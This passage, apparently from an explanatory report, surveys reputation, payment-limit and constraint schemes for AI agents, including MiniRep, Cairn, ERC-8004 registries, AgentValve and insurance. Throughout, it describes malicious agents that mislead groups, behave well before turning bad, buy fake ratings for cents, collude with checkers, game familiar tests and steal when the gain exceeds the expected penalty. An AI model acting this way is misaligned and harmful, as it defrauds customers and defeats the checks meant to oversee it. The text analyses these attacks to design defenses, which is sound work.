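| Mathematics, correct answers | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming, correct programs | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, exact matches | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

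In mathematics, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of 112 combinations of attack, models and malicious agents. But its lead was about 7.5 percentage points with or without an attack, so much of the gain probably comes from choosing better answers in general. For that, the small model's judgement of the current answer, which the other methods lacked, may matter more than the agents' records.

Without attacks, equal voting was the best of the other methods on three of the four measures, ahead of all the older reputation systems. Under attack, one of the reputation systems was ahead on every measure. A record seems most useful when some agents are trying to mislead the group. In programming tests where the attackers first built a good record, MiniRep beat the best alternative by only 1 to 3 percentage points in five of eight cases and tied with it in two.

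MiniRep updates reputations from its own quality estimates without learning the correct answers, so, like TRUST, it can penalise an agent that is right when the majority is wrong. Unlike MiniRep, Resnick and Sami's influence limiter updates reputations only after an outcome is known, and it guarantees an upper limit on damage.

### Ratings that fade

Agents also need to judge tools and other agents before using them. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a platform called Cairn where agents can look up such ratings and add their own. Like Johnson's simple score, it counts good and bad evidence from a starting value of 1 each, but the evidence loses half its weight every three days. If G and B are the remaining amounts of good and bad evidence and n is their sum, then

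average = (1 + G)/(2 + n), confidence = n/(n + 3),

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

A single rating of zero lowers a new tool's score only from 0.50 to 0.46, so one malicious reviewer can do little harm. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise a new tool's score to 0.82, but without new ratings it falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.51 after two weeks. Ten ratings of zero lower the score to 0.18, and it recovers to 0.49 after two weeks. An agent with a ruined reputation could therefore wait two weeks instead of changing its name.

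Chard and colleagues' simulations included agents that always gave wrong answers, agents that gave everyone else the worst rating, groups that praised one another, and agents that behaved well for a while before turning bad. The system caught 95% of the agents that turned bad before the simulation ended. Once caught, these agents got little work, their bad ratings faded, and they returned until new complaints exposed them again.

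The system withstood false ratings only while most raters were honest. As the share of dishonest raters approached half, it began to wrongly flag almost all honest agents. The tests of MiniRep included at most three malicious agents in ten, so they do not show what would happen near half. In an open system, an operator could create enough fake accounts to form a majority. Limiting how many agents can share one model would not stop an operator who used several models.

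Cairn's simulations also showed that strict penalties can make bad agents harder to detect. The simulations used F1 to measure how well the system detected agents that always answered wrongly. F1 falls when the system misses bad agents or flags good ones. It was 1.00 when customers chose agents at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with better scores. It fell to 0.07 when customers refused to use any agent below a minimum score and confidence level, because agents without customers received no new ratings. This figure overstates the harm, since agents without work cannot mislead anyone. But the system can no longer distinguish bad agents from untested ones, and an honest agent with a few unfair ratings has no way to recover. Giving poorly rated agents occasional low-risk jobs would continue to provide evidence about them.

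## Public reputation registries for AI agents

Anyone can submit ratings to a public registry, so the share of dishonest raters can't be fixed as it can in an experiment. Since 29 January 2026, the Ethereum blockchain has hosted AI agent registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard. Its designers want to let agents from different companies find and judge one another without a marketplace operator such as eBay.

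### What the three registries record

As Singh explains in *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), people at the Ethereum Foundation, Google, the wallet maker MetaMask and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It defines three registries:

| Registry | What it records | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file that describes the agent and its services | Anyone |
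| Reputation | A number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and optionally a link to a fuller review | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and the checker's score from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or operator asks, and the checker they name answers |

A customer of the code-reviewing agent could post a rating of 95 with the label "quality" and, optionally, attach proof of payment. The customer pays a small transaction fee but deposits no stake that would be lost if the rating were false. The registry calculates no official score. Customers choose whose ratings to count, and a built-in function returns the average of those ratings.

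Ethereum's first draft of its registry required an agent to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it, but the deployed version dropped this rule. The rule would have kept out complaints from strangers, but not false praise, because an operator could authorise its own fake customers.

Ethereum's validation registry would suit tasks where a customer needs more than other customers' opinions. A checker might repeat the work with its own deposit at risk, or verify a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the result. The registry would only record the outcome, and the checkers' own systems would handle any slashing of deposits.

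### Many registrations, few working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
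| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed at least one service. The number of working agents could be lower, because a listed service may not respond, or higher, because some working agents may have had invalid files.

An unused registration may have been made in good faith. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other accounts. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents customers can hire.

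### Ratings without evidence of a transaction

Xiong and colleagues found that almost no ratings included proof of payment or a reference to a specific task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so they also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a common system for payments between agents. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from another account, but the public record contains no evidence that they were customers.

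The numbers are also hard to compare. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. Hundreds of entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. Averaging a rating of 4 out of 5, a rating of 90 out of 100 and revenue of $1,600 would give a meaningless score of about 565.

An agent's record on one blockchain also doesn't carry over to another. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the two average scores were practically unrelated. An agent that ruins its reputation on one network can therefore keep operating on another, even under the same name.

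### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

A new blockchain account needs some of the network's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it its first coins. Xiong and colleagues identified the first sender for each reviewer, then that sender's own first sender, and so on. If account A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group and treated the group as a possible Sybil attack.

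| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers that the test flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding does not prove that one party controls the accounts. If 500 strangers buy their first coins from the same exchange, its wallet may be the first to send funds to all their accounts. The study excludes smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary account. A company might also pay the fees for its real customers' reviews. Accounts under common control can also provide honest feedback, for example if a monitoring service uses several to report whether agents are online.

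The test can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. Because the test excludes smart contracts, it would not have connected these accounts. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who had operated the contract.

The largest groups are unlikely to be coincidental, given how their reviewers behaved. On BSC, 20 reviewers linked by one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that network. Of these ratings, 73% were exactly 70, which looks automated but not necessarily like paid praise. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC.

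### The price of a better score

Suppose a customer hires only agents with an average of at least 90 out of 100. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach 90 is

n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings and an average of 88 needs only one more rating, a 100, which raises its average to 90.4. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each network needed just one added rating, and that 68–88% of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer. The median cost of posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

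An attacker can also lower a competitor's score. The registry accepts ratings far outside the range of 0 to 100, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average, now 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, to zero.

These calculations apply to customers who use the plain average of all ratings. The standard warns against this, and customers are meant to select reviewers they trust. Singh recommends counting only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. But on Base, only 0.6% of ratings include such proof, so a customer who followed this advice would find no usable record for most agents.

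A reputation does not work as a stake when fake ratings are cheap. Suppose an agent with nine ratings of 95 cheats its tenth customer, who gives it 0. Its average falls to 85.5, below the threshold. Five fake ratings of 100 bring it back to 90.3, at a cost of about 1.4 cents on Base or 28 cents on Ethereum. Even if the agent expected to earn $1,000 from its good score, it risked only the cost of repairing that score. Customers who realise this will ignore the score, and a good record will then bring in no extra work that an agent could lose by cheating.

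Little money depended on these scores in May. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median amount received was $0.70 and the average was $16.74. Their study did not test whether false ratings changed anyone's choice of agent or caused losses. The incentive to manipulate scores would grow if customers began to rely on them when making larger payments.

### Proposed repairs and later changes

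Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, none of which they have built:

- Each label would have a fixed scale, and the registry would reject numbers outside it.
- A median would replace the average, and each reviewer's influence would have a limit. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task.
- The cost of a rating would rise with its influence, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false.
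- Reviewers with a common funder would count as one.

Some defenses against fake ratings would help less than they seem to. Rated agents on Base had an average of 4.3 ratings, so even if a registry used the median, five fake ratings would usually be enough to control it. If the registry required proof of payment, an operator could pay its own agent from a second account, which costs only the fees. Counting reviewers with a common funder as one would discount some honest reviewers and lead attackers to hide their funding better. Requiring a deposit from reviewers is more promising, but somebody would have to decide which ratings are false, and honest reviewers may not want to risk money on a review that earns them nothing.

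By September 2026, the standard was still a draft, and the rule on who may post ratings had not changed. The official registries ran on more than 20 networks, but Singh reports that the developers had withdrawn the validation registry for rework and that it was not in the official release. Some teams offer their own checks in the meantime. One team describes on Ethereum's discussion forum testing a system that gives challengers at least 24 hours to dispute a result before it becomes final.

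### Stricter checks for riskier tasks

A customer who wants more than a public average could ask how others checked an agent's earlier work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, which is public, from trust, a threshold each customer sets for a particular task.

The *AgentReputation* framework keeps a separate record for each type of task and notes how thorough each check was. Passing an automated test counts for more than passing a code scan, and passing a hostile review by experts counts for the most. Rules based on these records determine which agent gets a job, what data it may access, how closely its work is checked and how much collateral it must deposit.

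In the paper's example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to expert reviewers. The framework favours the second agent, even though a single overall score would favour the first, and would either reject the first or demand more collateral from it. If the chosen agent later proves to have broken the rules, it loses collateral and its security record suffers.

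The example is invented, and nobody has tested the framework. Its weakest assumption is that a system can measure how thorough a check was. The paper acknowledges that no such measure exists yet, that agents may learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, and that checkers may collude with them. The framework also doesn't specify how much collateral is enough. An agent with an 85% success rate fails in about one audit in seven, and one failure could cost this customer $10 million.

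### Payment limits that fake accounts cannot raise

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Its payment system limits how much money customers can lose to dishonest agents, however many identities those agents create.

Each agent in AgentValve extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A customer can pay a seller only if enough unused trust connects them, either directly or through intermediaries. Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudster, and no other honest agent does. The fraudster creates 1,000 fake sellers that claim to trust one another with millions. Payments from honest customers to these sellers must still pass through the two original links, so the group can hold at most $20 of honest customers' money in payments awaiting feedback.

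A $5 payment works as follows:

1. The system finds a route and reserves $5 of trust on every link.
2. The customer pays and later rates the service.
3. After a positive rating, the system releases the reserved trust and adds $5 of direct trust from the customer to the seller. After a neutral rating, it only releases the reserved trust. After a negative one, the reserved trust disappears permanently.

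New sellers start with no links but can buy one for a non-refundable fee. A $20 fee buys $20 of trust from an account that the system's founders chose as trustworthy, so a fraudster who pays the fee and immediately takes $20 from a customer makes no profit.

Malicious customers could destroy honest sellers' links by leaving negative ratings. To do this through ordinary routes, they must first pay honest agents and rate them positively. If routes are limited to six links, the damage to trust between honest agents can't exceed five times what the attackers have paid to honest agents. But the attackers may have received useful services or refunds in return, so the attack could cost them much less than they paid.

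Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a network of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The maximum loss stayed at the original limit with up to 10,000 fake identities, whereas under two comparison rules based on public ratings, the maximum loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to process a common payment.

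The protection also blocked many honest payments. Even with the most generous limits on routes, only half of the test payments went through, though all were for about $12 or less. For 44% of the payments, there was not enough trust between the two accounts by any route. Almost all payments succeeded on denser artificial networks, so the system might work better in a mature market.

AgentValve relies most heavily on customers noticing failures before a deadline. If a customer gives no rating in time, the system records a neutral one and releases the trust. A seller with a $20 limit could deliver faulty work that nobody discovers for months and take another $20 after each deadline. The limit therefore caps losses at any one time, but total losses can be much larger. It also covers only the payment, even if a $5 code review misses a flaw that a thief could exploit for $50,000.

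### Setting a limit below what the agent would lose

AgentValve limits what customers can lose, but it does not compare that amount with what the seller would lose by cheating. After paying a $20 fee and serving one $20 order well, a seller has $40 of trust and may be able to take $40 at once. That $40 could be worth more to the seller than its future business, especially if it plans to leave.

To deter theft, the exposure limit has to stay below the expected penalty. Suppose an agent makes purchases worth $10,000 a month for its customers and earns a profit of $100 a month. It expects to stay in use for 20 more months, so its future profit is $2,000, ignoring interest. If customers caught it stealing, it could return under a new name and earn $500 in the same period. Its present reputation is therefore worth $1,500. If customers detect 60% of thefts, the expected loss from stealing is

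0.6 × $1,500 = $900.

The agent has a reason to steal whenever it can take more than $900 at once. How much it can take depends on when customers hand over the money:

| Payment schedule | Most the agent can take at once | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A month in advance | $10,000 | Yes |
| A week in advance | $2,333 | Yes |
| Daily, with purchases checked the same day | $333 | No |
| Daily, with purchases checked two days later | $1,000 | Yes |

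In the last case, the agent has three days' money that nobody has checked yet. A $167 bond would make up the difference, because 0.6 × ($1,500 + $167) is just over $1,000. Faster checks would also work.

Smaller advances protect customers better than giving the agent less work. If customers halved the agent's budget but still paid weekly, it could steal only $1,167. But its future profits would also halve, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, so its expected loss from stealing would fall to $450 and theft would still be profitable.

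The limit has to cover all customers and all copies of the agent together, and fall as retirement approaches. With five months left, the agent has at most $500 of future profit to lose, so the limit should be below $300. Even daily payments would be too large.

All these figures are estimates, and an operator who wants a higher limit has a reason to exaggerate its future profits, so customers should leave a wide margin. If they choose agents by the plain average in an ERC-8004 registry, no useful limit exists, because an agent can repair its score for a few cents.

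### Borrowing against a reputation

Xu proposes that agents that own nothing could borrow against what they would lose by cheating. An agent that would lose $1,500, for example, could in principle borrow against that amount. The registry would hold a score based on the agent's past work, and a default would damage that score. Xu does not model or test the idea.

Unlike most other uses of a reputational stake, a loan doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of work. If a payment due on Friday doesn't arrive, the lender knows the agent has defaulted. An agent with a reputation worth $1,500 would then have good reason to repay a $1,000 loan.

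Xu's proposal assumes that an agent's reputation is worth more to it than its total debt. But an agent whose reputation is worth $1,500 could borrow $1,000 from each of two lenders, default on both and come out $500 ahead. To prevent this, lenders would need a shared record of debts that covers every account under the same principal.

Unlike ordinary collateral, a damaged reputation also gives the lender nothing to sell. If 10% of borrowers default and the lender recovers nothing from them, it has to charge about 11% interest to break even. If it could recover half of each defaulted loan by selling collateral, about 5.6% would be enough. An agent that defaults through bad luck may also lose the customers it needs to earn the money back.

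ERC-8004 might allow an agent's reputation to serve as collateral for a loan, because the agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell along with the agent's ratings. A lender could hold the token until the agent repaid the loan, and sell it after a default. But the easier it is to seize and sell a reputation, the less customers can learn from it about the agent they are hiring.

### Harm that a lower score cannot repair

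If the purchasing agent sends $50,000 to a stranger by mistake, customers can lower its score to zero, but that won't recover the money. The threat of a lower score may not have influenced the agent at all, because it believed the payment was correct. Even if deterrence stopped 99 thefts out of 100, the victim of the remaining one would still need compensation.

A bond or insurance can cover financial losses. Xu suggests requiring agents to carry insurance, with premiums that depend on their reputation. Reputation is useful here because a poor record makes an agent more expensive to insure before it causes harm. Insurance is not enough if the harm exceeds the coverage or if money cannot repair it. Payment cannot make leaked medical records secret again or reverse a fatal dose of a drug, so someone has to stop such actions beforehand.

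Hu and Rong's 2025 comparison covers six ways for agents to trust one another, which *Trust Without Trusting* lists as brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. By "stake" they mean mainly money that an agent can lose. Four of the six matter most for risky actions:

| Method | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Make future work depend on past conduct | Fake ratings, agents about to leave, and victims who need compensation |
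| Money bond | Deter misconduct and compensate victims | Harm larger than the bond, and failures that nobody can establish |
| Proof | Show in advance that a particular program ran or a condition holds | Properties that no proof covers, such as good judgement |
| Constraint | Make a harmful action impossible | Dangers that the designer did not foresee, and useful actions that it also blocks |

A proof can show that a certain model wrote a code review, but the review may still be wrong. Xu also lists efficient proofs for large models as an unsolved problem. Constraints don't need such proofs. A $300 daily spending limit on the purchasing agent prevents the $50,000 mistake whether the agent is dishonest, careless or hacked. Xu suggests requiring several independent parties to approve larger payments, and having an emergency stop for agents that behave dangerously. The stop helps only if someone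 notices the danger in time, so irreversible actions need approval first.

Someone must have the power to enforce constraints on agents. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a closed network in which a central authority issues each agent's identity and approved regulators keep signed records of what agents do. After a ruling against an agent, a program can slash that agent's stake and withdraw its permissions. Issuing identities centrally makes fake ones harder to create, but everyone has to trust the regulators, and a signature identifies who submitted a record without showing that the record is true.

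Designers can use an agent's reputation to decide how far to relax its constraints. A new purchasing agent might need approval for every payment, while one with a long, well-checked record might need it only for payments above $300. Actions that could cause irreparable harm should still require approval, however good the agent's record.
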